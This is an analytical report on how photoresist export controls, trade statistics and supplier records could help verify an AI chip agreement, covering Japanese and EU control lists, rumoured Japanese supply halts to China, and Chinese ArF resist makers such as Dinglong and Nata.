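The list most naturally refers to the wavelength of the light source, so immersion makes no difference to whether it covers ArF resist. In water, the wavelength of 193 nm light shortens to 134 nm, because water's refractive index is about 1.44. If the list meant the wavelength in the liquid, it would cover ArF immersion resist. But the wavelength also shortens inside the resist film, so a definition based on wavelength inside a material would cover KrF resist as well.

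The US list supports this reading. Its item 3C002 has the same limits as the EU's, according to Base's *ECCN 3C002*, an online copy of the US rules. Base's *ECCN 3C992* describes a separate item covering positive resists for wavelengths from 193 to 370 nm, which includes ArF and KrF. The United States controls these only for anti-terrorism reasons, a much lighter restriction. Even this category would be of limited use to inspectors, because it doesn't separate immersion resist from the older 248 nm and 365 nm grades.

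| Resist | Wavelength | On the Wassenaar-based lists? |
|---|---|---|
| KrF | 248 nm | No |
| ArF, dry or immersion | 193 nm | No |
| EUV, chemically amplified | 13.5 nm | Yes |
| EUV, liquid metal-oxide | 13.5 nm | Yes |
| Precursors for dry EUV resist | 13.5 nm once deposited | Unclear |

The lists also cover some resists for electron-beam lithography and for nanoimprint lithography, in which a machine presses the pattern into the resist with a template. A state that tried nanoimprint because it lacked EUV scanners might therefore need a listed resist.

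Earlier Wassenaar lists set the upper wavelength limit at 245 nm, which covered positive ArF resist. The member states later lowered the limit to 193 nm. They could raise it again, though returning to 245 nm would cover ordinary dry ArF resist as well as the immersion grades.

Metal-oxide resists, a newer kind of EUV material, are usually negative, meaning that the exposed parts stay on the wafer. The first entry would exclude them, but the second covers both positive and negative resists.

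Dry resist is a harder case because it reaches the fab as precursors. METI's official interpretation, last amended in July 2024, says that "resist" includes the resin used as its base polymer, but doesn't mention precursors, photoacid generators or monomers. The list's separate entry for very pure metal-organic compounds names aluminium, gallium and indium but not tin, the metal in most of these resists. A supplier might therefore reasonably conclude that a tin precursor didn't need a licence as a resist.

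Including the resin could prevent a state from importing the polymer and mixing the resist at home. The control is less useful in practice because some EUV resists use polymers from the same family as KrF resin, so a licensing officer would have to know which resist the buyer meant to make.

### A definition based on performance

Wavelength alone does not distinguish resist for a 7 nm chip from resist for an ordinary 28 nm one. The EU's rules for scanners are more precise. A newer entry, 3B501, covers scanners with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer if they can print features of 45 nm or less and align successive patterns to within 1.5 nm. The feature size is calculated using the Rayleigh formula with a k₁ of 0.25, which gives about 36 nm for a typical immersion scanner.

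The choice of k₁ can decide whether a machine is controlled. The 2021 version of Japan's order also had a 45 nm limit for scanners but set k₁ at 0.35. That formula gives 50 nm for the same scanner, just outside the limit.

The EU controls the best immersion scanners but not the resist used in them. Regulators could write a similar test for resist, such as one covering any ArF resist sold for immersion lithography below a certain pitch. But a resist has no fixed resolution, because the result also depends on the scanner, the mask and the bake. Exporters could understate what their resist can do, and SMIC could probably make some of its finest layers by starting from fairly coarse lines anyway.

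Requiring reports on all sales of ArF immersion resist would be simpler for an AI agreement. This would cover a lot of ordinary trade, but the rule would record sales without blocking them.

### What Japan requires for sales to China

Japan requires an export licence for EUV resist whatever the destination, so METI can record sales to China. Exporters may be able to use a bulk licence, depending on the item, the destination and their compliance procedures. China cannot buy EUV scanners, so its EUV resist purchases should be small and mainly for research.

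ArF immersion resist is more important than EUV resist for a hidden Chinese chip line, but it isn't on Japan's export control list. It falls under the "catch-all" rules for unlisted goods. According to METI's August 2019 announcement, exporters need a licence under these rules if the goods might be used to develop weapons of mass destruction or conventional arms.

Japan tightened the catch-all rules for conventional arms in October 2025. Exporters selling certain sensitive goods to countries outside the white list must now check for signs of military use themselves and apply for a licence if they find any. Previously, for most of these countries, they needed a licence only if METI notified them, and METI can still require one for a particular sale in this way.

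The new rules help METI identify suspicious buyers, but they are still about weapons. A fab that makes 7 nm chips for a civilian data centre could violate an AI agreement without being a military end user. Its orders for ArF immersion resist would normally need no licence unless METI had reason to suspect military use. Export controls can also cover a specific buyer, but a hidden fab would presumably order through a company that had given no cause for such controls.

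Japan's later changes don't appear to close this gap. Thomson Reuters' *Japan updates export control regulations* (2025) describes amendments that took effect between November 2025 and February 2026. The new controlled items include equipment for making peptides and certain metal powders, but not resist.

One part of the update could serve as a model for a rule on immersion resist. Companies must tell METI before they transfer certain technologies abroad, and METI requires a licence only if talks don't resolve its concerns. The scheme now covers 19 technologies. It applies to know-how rather than resist itself, but a similar rule for immersion resist would give the government a record of every sale while letting nearly all of them go ahead.

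### How much individual licensing would reveal

If individual licences were extended to ArF immersion resist, exporters in all countries together would need about 320 to 630 a year to supply China, assuming each licence covered 100 one-gallon bottles. This is based on the estimate from scanner numbers that China uses 120,000 to 240,000 litres a year, or roughly 32,000 to 63,000 bottles. Smaller shipments and a wide range of products would increase the number of licences, but a large licensing office could probably handle them.

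Such a system would make a new buyer easy to spot. The small hidden immersion line described earlier needs about 20 bottles a month. If a company with no declared fab applied for that amount, the licensing office could ask where its scanners were. Splitting the order into smaller parcels wouldn't do much to hide it if every parcel needed a licence from the same office.

An order from an established fab would be much harder to judge, because the buyer's stated end use might be true for most of the bottles. The approved amount may also overstate consumption, since a buyer can request more than it needs in case of delays.

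Only Samsung and SK hynix made chips with EUV in South Korea, so METI already knew roughly who should be buying EUV resist and on what scale. It did not need to estimate how much resist each fab should use, and there is no published evidence that it tried.

### How South Korean buyers found other sources

The first alternative supplier emerged within weeks. In August 2019 the Japanese business press, citing a South Korean professor, reported that Samsung was buying EUV resist from a company in Belgium. Many believed the supplier was the joint company that JSR and imec had set up there. If so, Samsung was importing its resist from a different country but still relying on a Japanese resist maker.

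Samsung could move quickly because the Belgian plant already existed. If the plant's resist was the same as the Japanese one, or nearly so, Samsung would also have avoided most of the months of testing that a new resist requires.

The purchase from Belgium would have left no export record in Japan, but it would still have been subject to EU export controls. EUV resist is also on the EU's control list, and exporters need authorisation to send listed goods from the EU to South Korea. Belgian officials should therefore have had some record of the sales. Governments with a shared control list can track such trade, but only if they also share their licensing data.

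The other alternatives took longer. In January 2020 South Korea's industry ministry announced that the American company DuPont would invest $28 million in Cheonan, south of Seoul, to develop and make EUV resist and polishing pads for wafers. (DuPont has since spun off this business as Qnity.) An EUV resist from the South Korean maker Dongjin Semichem reportedly passed Samsung's tests in December 2021. A year later, South Korean media reported that Samsung was using it in production for one layer.

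| Step | When | Time since 4 July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of Samsung's purchases from Belgium | August 2019 | About 5 weeks |
| DuPont's investment announced | January 2020 | 6 months |
| Dongjin reportedly passes Samsung's tests | December 2021 | About 2 years 5 months |
| Samsung reportedly uses Dongjin's resist for one layer | December 2022 | About 3 years 5 months |

The reports about Dongjin seem to conflict with Digital Today's 2026 description of the company as still developing its EUV resist. Both could be right if Samsung adopted the resist for an undemanding layer while Dongjin kept working on resist for finer ones. Either way, more than three years of government support and an interested customer did not produce a general replacement for Japanese EUV resist.

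Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell from about 93% in 2018 to about 77% in 2022, according to the Korea International Trade Association. These figures cover all types of resist but exclude what South Korean companies make domestically, so Japan's share of total demand was lower. South Korea's industry ministry said in 2021 that dependence on Japan for EUV resist had fallen below half, largely because of imports from Belgium. Resist from JSR's Belgian plant counts as non-Japanese in such figures, so dependence on Japanese companies probably fell much less.

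A state with a hidden fab would have fewer options than Samsung, which could buy openly from friendly countries and ask suppliers for help. But it might start preparing earlier. South Korea had only three days' notice of the new rules, whereas a state negotiating an AI agreement would know months or years in advance that reporting was coming. In that time it could find a supplier in a country outside the agreement, or qualify a domestic ArF resist, which is easier to make than the EUV resist Dongjin was attempting.

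## Reported halts of Japanese resist deliveries to China

Japan announced its 2019 licence requirement for South Korea in advance and named the three materials. Reports that Japanese resist stopped reaching China in 2021, late 2025 and mid-2026 are much harder to judge, because none of them rests on a published statement by a supplier or the Japanese government. If outsiders can't tell whether supply to a whole country has stopped, they are unlikely to notice a few bottles going to an undeclared fab.

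### Shin-Etsu's deliveries in 2021

The account of the 2021 halt comes from a Chinese columnist with the pen name Kong Yiji, whom Asia Times quoted in 2025. According to the columnist, Shin-Etsu halted deliveries to China because of production constraints, and SMIC's "efficiency" dropped by 20%. The columnist added that the chipmaker Yangtze Memory then delivered chips late because Chinese fabs had run out of resist. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports* (2025) repeats the 20% figure, qualified with "reportedly". Neither article quotes Shin-Etsu or explains what "efficiency" means.

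If the 20% figure refers to a drop in output, it is hard to believe. SMIC reported using more than 98% of its capacity in every quarter of 2021, so a drop that large must have been brief or limited to a few production lines. Shin-Etsu may well have rationed its resist that year, but the effect was too small to show in SMIC's published results.

### The claims of November and December 2025

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that the Japanese military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Around 18 November, while officials from the two countries were meeting in Beijing to ease the tension, posts on Chinese social media claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had suspended photoresist shipments to China.

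Asia Times pointed out that Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, not photoresist. Mitsubishi Chemical makes a raw material for resist. The posts named none of the five leading Japanese suppliers, a mistake that someone who knew about the shipments would be unlikely to make. Asia Times suspected that Chinese stock speculators were behind the posts. From 19 to 24 November, shares in one Chinese company that investors associate with photoresist rose by 46.5%, and shares in two others rose by 11% and 14%.

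The rumour sounded more certain as it spread. On 1 December the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily reported in *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* that Japan appeared to have stopped shipments completely. It cited Asia Times and took the naming of Canon and Nikon as a sign that the measure was real. But Asia Times had called the claims unverified and explained why the names were wrong. An inspector could not count the two articles as separate confirmations, because both reported the same rumour.

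Taiwan's Commercial Times published a more plausible version, which TrendForce summarised on 3 December, saying that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had paused ArF shipments to certain Chinese fabs. Both companies make ArF resist. But the newspaper also put their combined share of the world resist market at about 80%, which is far too high. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo puts its own share at 26.1%, and Shin-Etsu's must be below the 19% held by JSR, the second-largest supplier.

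Industry sources suggested to the same newspaper that the speculation began because Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had restricted supplies to smaller Chinese fabs. This explanation is so similar to the story about 2021 that someone may have mixed up the two episodes.

A political halt would probably affect ArF resist and the most advanced Chinese fabs, while a shortage of KrF capacity would affect KrF resist and the customers with the least bargaining power, perhaps in other countries too. Shin-Etsu's delivery records would show which pattern occurred, but no public data break down resist deliveries by grade and customer.

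The only official statement was a denial, which is known second-hand. *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, mentions reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, rejected the claims at a press conference on 3 December. Even if the denial was accurate, a supplier could have cut off a few customers on its own.

In January, observers still discussed a halt as something Japan might do. In The Star's *As Beijing targets Tokyo over Takaichi's Taiwan remarks* (2026), an economist at the Japan Research Institute calls chipmaking equipment and chemicals "important cards" for Japan.

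### The claims of mid-2026

On 14 June 2026 a user of Eastmoney's stock forum wrote that China had imported only 40 to 50 tonnes of resist from Japan in April and May. The post cited customs data and added that imports of ArF and EUV resist had been zero for five months. A longer version circulating by the end of June said that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm had stopped accepting Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist and had withdrawn their engineers from China.

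This time the rumour named the right companies, but the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times attributed it to market talk, and the Taiwanese site yam News found only self-published online accounts behind it (*大陸不是南韓*, 2026). None of the four suppliers had announced anything. Huxiu also found no coverage in Japan's trade press, and looked up the Chinese customs figures.

| 2026 | Resist imports from Japan, Chinese customs data (tonnes) | Rumoured figure (tonnes) |
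|---|---|---|
| January | 1,622 | 69.2 |
| February | 1,495 | 0 |
| March | 1,958 | 42.1 |
| April and May | 3,849 | 40–50 |

The customs total for the first quarter is about 46 times the rumoured one. The rumoured figures are also inconsistent with each other. The first-quarter figure was supposedly a fall of 95%, which implies imports of about 740 tonnes a month a year earlier. The forum post gave a fall of 80 to 90% for April and May, which implies at most 250 tonnes a month a year earlier. The post also appeared several days before China normally publishes detailed trade figures for May.

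Huxiu's customs figures for the five months add up to 8,924 tonnes, whereas yam News gives 21,100 tonnes for the same months and says its figure comes from the same official database. One outlet may have included other countries or another tariff code. Neither total is compatible with a collapse in imports.

Japanese trade data support the same conclusion. The Ministry of Finance's *Value of Exports and Imports April 2026* (2026) puts exports of "photographic supplies" to China at ¥29.4 billion, 32.2% more than in April 2025. The category is wider than resist, and higher prices may explain part of the rise. But the figure comes from a different government, and a complete halt in resist deliveries should have reduced it sharply. The same tables show a 26.3% fall in exports of chipmaking machinery to China, so large drops can appear in them.

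The figures also count against the claims in late 2025 that Japan had stopped all deliveries in mid-November. If it had, Chinese imports should have been close to zero by January.

It is harder to dismiss yam News' narrower argument that total imports could stay high while Japan held back only the advanced grades. yam News reports that new ArF orders had almost disappeared, and that Japan decided in November 2025 to put ArF resist on the export control list and extend licence reviews from 30 to 90 days. But Thomson Reuters' summary of Japan's export control changes that winter includes no such decision, and Huxiu says Japan has never included resist in its export bans.

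Chinese production provides some indirect evidence that resist imports continued. SMIC's fabs were nearly full in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of that quarter, any resist delivered before a mid-November halt would have been more than seven months old, and TrendForce gives the shelf life of advanced resist as three to six months. Chinese makers supplied hardly any immersion resist, so SMIC could not easily have kept its fabs so busy without fresh imports. Those imports could, however, have come from plants outside Japan.

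Actual government measures tend to leave better evidence. In September 2026 China began requiring deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of dichlorosilane, a gas used to deposit thin films on chips. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) names two of the affected Japanese exporters, including Shin-Etsu, and reports a protest by Kihara. A supplier that quietly turned down orders would leave no such public record.

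### What the tariff codes separate

Customs statistics can be only as detailed as the codes that traders use to declare their goods. Most countries share the first six digits of these codes, under a system run by the World Customs Organization, and each country may add more. Heading 3707 covers chemical preparations for photographic uses. Its subheading 3707.10 is for sensitising emulsions, and 3707.90 is for everything else, including photoresist.

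Japan does not subdivide customs code 3707.90, according to Treayo's trade data page *Japan HS 3707*. The Japanese tariff site kanzei.or.jp lists the export code as 3707.90-000, measured in kilograms. Japanese exports of EUV resist therefore fall under the same code as chemicals for developing photographs.

China's ten-digit code, 3707909010, is more precise. Treayo describes it only as 光刻胶, or photoresist. The code separates resist from other photographic chemicals but doesn't distinguish between kinds of resist. It covers ArF immersion resist for 7 nm chips, KrF resist, old grades for 365 nm light, and the resist that display makers spread over large glass panels.

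The rumoured figure of zero for ArF and EUV resists can't have come from China's published statistics, because they have no category for those resists. Someone with access to individual customs declarations could in principle have worked it out, but neither the forum post nor the later versions described such a source.

The codes also don't cover goods that a fab or resist maker could use instead of finished resist. Resins, photoacid generators and the metal precursors for dry resist would probably fall under other headings, among much larger volumes of plastics and organic chemicals.

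Customs data work much better for a chemical with its own code. According to Japanese customs figures in S&P Global's *JAPAN DATA* (2026), Japan exported no ethylene dichloride, an industrial chemical, to South Korea in 2025 and 0.88 tonnes to the Philippines. Customs offices can evidently record flows this small, and a small hidden immersion line would use about the same weight of resist in a year.

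Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is another example. Outsiders could see when China stopped exporting it to Japan and when exports resumed four months later, as Nurmamat (2026) reported in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*.

Japan and China could each create a separate customs code for ArF immersion resist. This would make a complete halt in deliveries easy to see, since China uses roughly 10 to 20 tonnes a month, according to the estimate from scanner numbers. Ordinary changes in orders could still hide the resist used by a secret production line, which would be less than 1% of the total for a small line and less than 10% for a large one.

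The new code would also depend on honest declarations. Customs officers can't identify an immersion resist by looking at the bottle, and a buyer who wanted to hide a purchase could ask for a vaguer description. But the supplier would have to take part in the deception, or a middleman would have to change the paperwork later.

### What the unit price can show

Advanced resist costs far more than older kinds, so the average price per kilogram might reveal how much of it a country imports. For April 2026, the value comes from Japan's export figures and the weight from the Chinese import figures that Huxiu reports:

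¥29,354 million ÷ 1,910,000 kg ≈ ¥15,400 per kg

That is about $96 at the exchange rate in Xinhua's *Japan's imports from China set to hit record high in 2026* (2026). This figure is probably too high for resist alone, since the Japanese value includes other photographic supplies. Some shipments will also have left Japan in one month and cleared Chinese customs in the next.

Suppose that advanced resist costs $475 per kilogram and everything else $50. (A litre of resist weighs about a kilogram.) If s is the advanced share by weight, then:

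475s + 50(1 − s) = 96

This gives s ≈ 10.8%, or about 207 tonnes in the month. If the other resists cost $80 instead of $50, the share falls to about 4%, or 77 tonnes. At $96 it falls to zero, so a moderate change in one assumed price can remove all the advanced resist from the estimate. The 207- and 77-tonne estimates are also several times the 10 to 20 tonnes of immersion resist that China probably uses in a month.

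The Japanese category must contain much besides resist. Huxiu puts China's resist market at $771 million in 2024. In April 2026, Japan was shipping photographic supplies to China at a rate of about $2.2 billion a year, nearly three times as much. Even if the Chinese market had doubled in the meantime, about 30% of the category would have to be something else.

Inspectors could not detect a small hidden production line from the average price. The line's 75 kilograms of resist a month would raise the average by about one and a half cents, while a 1% change in the exchange rate moves it by almost a dollar.

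Prices are more informative for individual shipments. An invoice for 40 kilograms at $475 a kilogram would stand out among invoices at $50, and a customs officer can see it, though the public can't. But if immersion resists for 28 nm and 7 nm chips cost about the same, the officer couldn't tell them apart by price.

### Re-exports and production outside Japan

Import statistics usually record where goods were made, and export statistics record where they are going, as far as the exporter knows. If a distributor in a third country buys Japanese resist and resells it to China, Japan may count an export to the third country while China counts an import from Japan. Comparing the two sets of figures can reveal such indirect shipments when the amounts are large. The comparison is weak for resist because Japan's export category is much wider than China's import category.

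A Chinese fab could switch to its Japanese supplier's plant outside Japan, as Samsung reportedly did in 2019. Chinese resist imports from Japan would then fall even though the fab used as much resist as before. If the resist is processed in more than one country, its recorded origin may depend on where the last important step took place.

Japanese companies report photoresist technology transfers to METI in advance, even when the recipient is their own subsidiary, according to Huxiu's *日本新增5项对华出口管制，中国产业界这次不怕了* (2026). This gives Japan information about its companies' foreign plants that isn't in the trade figures. The reports could help inspectors list the plants able to make advanced resist, but not trace what those plants sell.

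### Public statistics against suppliers' records

Public trade data could confirm a complete halt in deliveries. Chinese imports from Japan would fall from nearly 2,000 tonnes a month to almost nothing, and Japan's exports of photographic supplies would drop too. Detailed figures appear within weeks, so confirmation would come while fabs still had resist in storage.

A halt limited to ArF immersion resist would be almost invisible in the same figures.

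| Amount of resist | Tonnes a month | Share of April 2026 imports from Japan |
|---|---|---|
| All resist imported from Japan | 1,910 | 100% |
| Smallest change from one month to the next, January to May | 29 | 1.5% |
| All immersion resist that China uses | 10–20 | 0.5–1% |
| Large hidden immersion line | 0.9 | 0.05% |
| Small hidden immersion line | 0.075 | 0.004% |

Huxiu's figures refute the claim of a 95% fall in imports, but they can't show whether Japanese companies stopped taking ArF orders, because even the smallest monthly change was larger than China's entire estimated use of immersion resist. That change was also nearly 400 times what a small hidden line would need.

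A halt in immersion resist deliveries to China would not be clear from company accounts. China provided 20.5% of Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's sales in 2025, so the loss of all its Chinese business would be obvious to shareholders, but immersion resist is a much smaller part of that business. At $475 a litre, China's entire estimated use of immersion resist would cost $57 million to $114 million a year. If Tokyo Ohka Kogyo supplied 14.4% of it, in line with its share of ArF resist, a halt would reduce the company's sales by about 1% or less, which currency movements could hide.

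The suppliers' own records would settle most of these questions quickly. Inspectors would need records of Shin-Etsu's and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's deliveries by product, plant and customer from about September 2025 to January 2026. If ArF deliveries to SMIC continued while KrF deliveries to small fabs fell, the capacity explanation would be right. Inspectors would also need records of refused orders, which don't appear in delivery data.

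A Chinese fab that lost its deliveries from Shin-Etsu might buy more from JSR's plant in Belgium, and an inspector who saw only JSR's sales might take the increase as a sign of a new production line. Inspectors would have to combine the records of all the main suppliers, including their foreign plants, before treating a change in orders as suspicious.

Even a false rumour of a halt gives fabs an innocent reason to build up stocks of resist. Supplier records would show the extra orders but not the reason for them, so inspectors would have to go to the fab and count the bottles.

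A real halt in deliveries would make a count of a declared fab's resist stock more useful, because the stock should then shrink only as fast as declared production uses it. If 2,400 litres were supposed to last six months and ran out in four, the fab's operator would have to explain where the extra 200 litres a month had gone.

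## Chinese makers of ArF immersion resist

Foreign sales records are of little use if a hidden fab can buy its resist in China. Several Chinese companies now make ArF immersion resist, and one, Hubei Dinglong, has delivered some to fabs that use it in production. Chinese plants can make far more than a hidden line would need. It is much less clear that their resist works at 7 nm.

### The five main companies

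Reports on Chinese resist tend to mix up five facts: how much a plant could make in a year, which products customers have approved, how much they have ordered, how much they have received, and the finest node at which a fab uses the resist in production. A company can have a large plant and still have no resist in use at an advanced node.

Dinglong, a listed company in Wuhan, is better known for the pads and liquids that fabs use to polish wafers. It began developing KrF and ArF resist in 2022. TrendForce's *China's Photoresist* (2024) reports that Dinglong received its first orders for both kinds in December 2024, from two Chinese wafer manufacturers.

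Dinglong's first production line can make 30 tonnes of resist a year, and its second can make 300. Both figures cover KrF and ArF resist together, so neither shows how much immersion resist the company could make. Tang (2023), in *China’s Dinglong to Build USD113 Million IC Photoresist Factory*, put the planned investment at 804 million yuan, and Tang (2026), in *Dinglong Starts Mass Production at China’s First Full-Process IC Photoresist Plant*, reported the start of production in March 2026.

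Dinglong has developed more than 40 resists. Nearly 30 have reached customer testing, and eight have bulk orders. Hubei Dinglong's *Announcement on Voluntary Disclosure of Progress on Significant Orders* (2026) divides the eight into four ArF and four KrF products. When it was published in the second quarter, the company had delivered hundreds of gallons of ArF immersion and KrF resist since 20 March to two leading Chinese chipmakers, which were using it in mass production. The two had just ordered nearly 1,000 gallons more, or about 3.8 tonnes, which is 1.3% of what the new plant can make in a year.

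Dinglong does not name the chipmakers or the node. Its description of ArF immersion resist as a material for nodes from 65 nm to 7 nm refers to the industry's general use of such resist. Dinglong itself plans to increase sales for mature nodes first, and treats immersion resist for 28 nm to 7 nm, including its performance in multi-patterning, as still needing breakthroughs.

Jiangsu Nata, which mainly makes specialty gases and other chemicals for chipmaking, has been selling ArF resist for longer. Three of its ArF resists had passed customers' tests and gone on sale by the end of 2024, according to the summary of its annual report, 南大光电's *2024 年年度报告摘要* (2025). By the end of 2025, six had passed and resist revenue had exceeded 20 million yuan, according to a stockbroker's note, 赵's *前驱体与电子特气基本盘稳健，ArF光刻胶产业化进程加快* (2026). These counts don't separate immersion resist from dry ArF.

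Nata's ArF line reportedly has a capacity of 50 tonnes a year, and its ArF sales in 2024 were reportedly just over 10 million yuan. Dinglong charges 7,000 to 45,000 yuan a gallon for KrF and ArF resist. At those prices, Nata's sales would come to roughly 220 to 1,430 gallons, or 0.8 to 5.4 tonnes, which is 2% to 11% of its line's capacity. The lower end is more likely, because ArF resist usually costs more than KrF.

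The finest nodes Nata has announced are fairly old. It reported in December 2020 that a memory maker had approved one of its ArF resists for 50 nm flash memory, and in 2021 that a logic fab had approved one at 55 nm. Later approvals may be for finer nodes.

Xuzhou B&C is a private company that makes resist and its ingredients. According to press reports, its ArF resists cover the 45 nm to 28 nm nodes and might work at 14 nm. Reaching 14 nm wouldn't necessarily require a better resist, because chips at that node typically have a metal pitch of about 64 nm. A fab using self-aligned double patterning would first print lines at a 128 nm pitch, which is easy for immersion lithography. The company's chairman is reportedly working to a five-year timeline, which suggests that much work remains.

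Red Avenue New Materials entered the resist business by buying a controlling stake in Kempur Microelectronics, a resist maker in Beijing. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet Finance WUJI, counts it among the very few Chinese companies able to mass-produce ArF resist. Red Avenue also supplies electronic materials to several leading Chinese fabs that process 200 mm and 300 mm wafers. However, this capability does not show that its customers buy ArF resist, and they may be buying KrF or older grades.

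Hengkun New Materials is strongest in the layers that go under the resist. Sales of one of these, a carbon coating, reached 232 million yuan in 2024, according to TrendForce. Its KrF resist brought in only 13.52 million yuan that year, though this was nearly 30 times the 2022 figure. Its ArF immersion resist has reportedly passed validation but is not on the list of products the company makes in volume.

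| Company | Annual capacity | Products approved or ordered | Latest sales or deliveries | Finest node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinglong | 330 tonnes, KrF and ArF | Four ArF and four KrF with bulk orders | Hundreds of gallons delivered, nearly 1,000 more ordered | In production, node undisclosed |
| Nata | 50 tonnes of ArF (reported) | Six ArF approved | Over 20 million yuan in 2025 | 50 nm memory and 55 nm logic, approved |
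| Xuzhou B&C | – | – | – | 28 nm (press reports) |
| Red Avenue and Kempur | – | ArF in mass production (press reports) | – | – |
| Hengkun | – | ArF immersion approved (press reports) | 13.52 million yuan of KrF in 2024 | – |

A dash means there is no firm figure. None of the five makers has publicly identified a fab that uses its immersion resist to make 7 nm chips.

The $475 a litre used above to estimate a hidden line's resist purchases may be too low. Dinglong's price list runs from roughly $260 to $1,700 a litre, at about seven yuan to the dollar. At the top price, the small immersion line would spend about $1.5 million a year on resist and the large one about $18 million. Both amounts are still trivial compared with the value of the chips.

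### Why capacity is so far ahead of sales

Part of the gap is deliberate, because Dinglong builds large plants before it has the customers, and the plants can take years to fill. It has mass-produced polishing pads since 2016, but its pad plants ran at only 30% of capacity in 2023. That rose to 79% in 2025 and 85% in the first four months of 2026.

Dinglong's polishing liquids are further behind. In 2024 the company raised capacity for these and related cleaning solutions from 7,000 to 27,000 tonnes. Output nearly doubled, but the share of capacity in use fell from 26% to 13%. A new resist plant using very little of its capacity is therefore fairly normal for Dinglong, and doesn't by itself show that the resist is bad.

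A maker must also remove traces of metal from the resist, which can spoil transistors, and tiny lumps of polymer, which can block part of a pattern. In immersion lithography, the scanner drags a film of water across the wafer at high speed. If the resist's surface doesn't repel the water well enough, droplets stay behind and leave marks that print as defects. A resist that prints well in a laboratory can still fail in a fab because one in every few wafers has such a mark.

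Consistency is hard to prove quickly. If a fab has used n batches in a row without a fault, it can be 95% confident only that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. If a batch is 50 gallons, Dinglong's latest orders of nearly 1,000 gallons come to about 20 batches, and even if all of them were faultless, the true fault rate could be as high as 15%. To lower that limit to 1%, the fab would need about 300 faultless batches, which would take almost six years at one batch a week.

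Fabs don't wait that long, because they also test each batch on arrival and know something about how the supplier makes it. But in 2019 a faulty batch from a trusted supplier went into production unnoticed at TSMC, and a new supplier has no reputation to lose.

Dinglong's prices suggest that a fab would gain little by taking that risk. At 1 mL per coat, a one-gallon bottle covers about 3,800 wafers. If those are worth $4,000 each, as assumed earlier, an undetected bad bottle could ruin about $15 million of wafers. A 20% discount on Dinglong's most expensive resist would save about $1,300 a bottle. The change would lose the fab money if it raised the chance of such an accident by more than about one in 12,000 per bottle.

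A Chinese fab therefore needs another reason to switch, and fear of losing its Japanese supplier is an obvious one. The reported halts of 2021 and 2025, whether or not they happened, gave fabs a reason to approve a Chinese resist as a backup, and they could still buy the Japanese product for most of their wafers. That would explain why Dinglong has many products in testing but has sold so few litres.

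Testing a new resist also takes scanner time, and SMIC's fabs have little to spare because they are nearly full. A fab usually tries the resist on a few wafers, then on complete lots, and then watches the finished chips for months. It repeats much of this for every layer.

Dinglong can do some of the early work itself because it has its own KrF and ArF immersion lithography tools. Inspectors would want to know about these tools too, because one immersion scanner could make about two-thirds of the exposures that the small hidden line would need, and a count limited to fabs would miss a scanner at a chemical company.

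### Resist ingredients made in China

Imported ingredients have been another obstacle. A Chinese company that mixes resist from Japanese resin and photoacid generator depends on Japan almost as much as a fab that buys finished resist. A supplier can also change a raw material without knowing how that will affect the resist maker's recipe.

Dinglong now makes the three main ingredients of its resists: monomers, the resins made from them, and photoacid generators. Its KrF resist is based on polyhydroxystyrene and its ArF immersion resist on polyacrylate, the usual polymer families for those wavelengths. The new plant handles every step from synthesising the small molecules to filling the bottles. The company buys some key materials from other Chinese suppliers. Its policy is to replace foreign sources with domestic ones, and to make a material itself if no domestic supplier is good enough.

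南大光电 describes a similar range. The research centre at Nata's subsidiary in Ningbo can develop monomers, resins and photosensitisers (the light-sensitive ingredients). This doesn't show how much of each ingredient the company makes or whether all six approved resists use them.

It is also harder to make an ingredient consistently than to make it once. An ArF resin is a mixture of chains of different lengths, built from several monomers. If the proportions drift, some chains dissolve too early and others too late, which makes the edges of the printed lines rougher. A fab will notice that change even if it doesn't care who made the resin.

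Some of these ingredients are exported. Xuzhou B&C has reportedly sold monomers to foreign resist makers, and Changzhou Tronly, another Chinese chemical company, has long supplied photoinitiators to Japanese resist makers, mainly for circuit boards and displays. Exports are useful evidence of quality, though sales to makers of circuit-board resist are much weaker evidence than sales to makers of immersion resist. A Japanese company that uses Chinese monomers in its own immersion resist has tested them to its own standard, and its records would show how often it rejected a batch.

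When a resist maker uses domestic ingredients, inspectors lose the clue that orders to foreign monomer makers might have given. The state then needs to buy only ordinary chemicals abroad, such as solvents, which thousands of factories buy. A resist plant might still import filters, high-purity bottles and test instruments, but these would be equally useful for making KrF resist.

The records would then be inside China. Dinglong sells directly to chipmakers, and its production system tracks each order up to the warehouse. An AI agreement that China had joined could require the company to declare every delivery of ArF immersion resist. Inspectors would have to check those declarations against resin and monomer use at the plant, as they would check a fab's resist against its wafers.

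### How much of its own resist China makes

Estimates put China's self-supply at under 1% for ArF immersion resist and about 10% for all semiconductor resist. The 40% figure sometimes cited beside them is a target for all resist.

Chinese fabs spent an estimated 7.0 billion yuan on wafer resist in 2025, about half of it on ArF resist (see table). The shares in the third column are assumptions, chosen to show how a low figure for ArF can be consistent with a higher overall figure.

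| Resist | Spending in China, 2025 | Assumed Chinese share | Sales by Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArF, dry and immersion | 3.5 billion yuan | 1% | 35 million yuan |
| KrF | 2.4 billion yuan | 10% | 240 million yuan |
| Older grades | 1.1 billion yuan | 40% | 440 million yuan |
| Total | 7.0 billion yuan | 10% | 715 million yuan |

Older grades contribute most to the total. Suzhou Ruihong, for example, has made resist for more than 30 years and sells its 365 nm product in quantity to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Figures for "photoresist" in general can be higher still because they may include resist for printed circuit boards, which makes up most of what Chinese makers supply.

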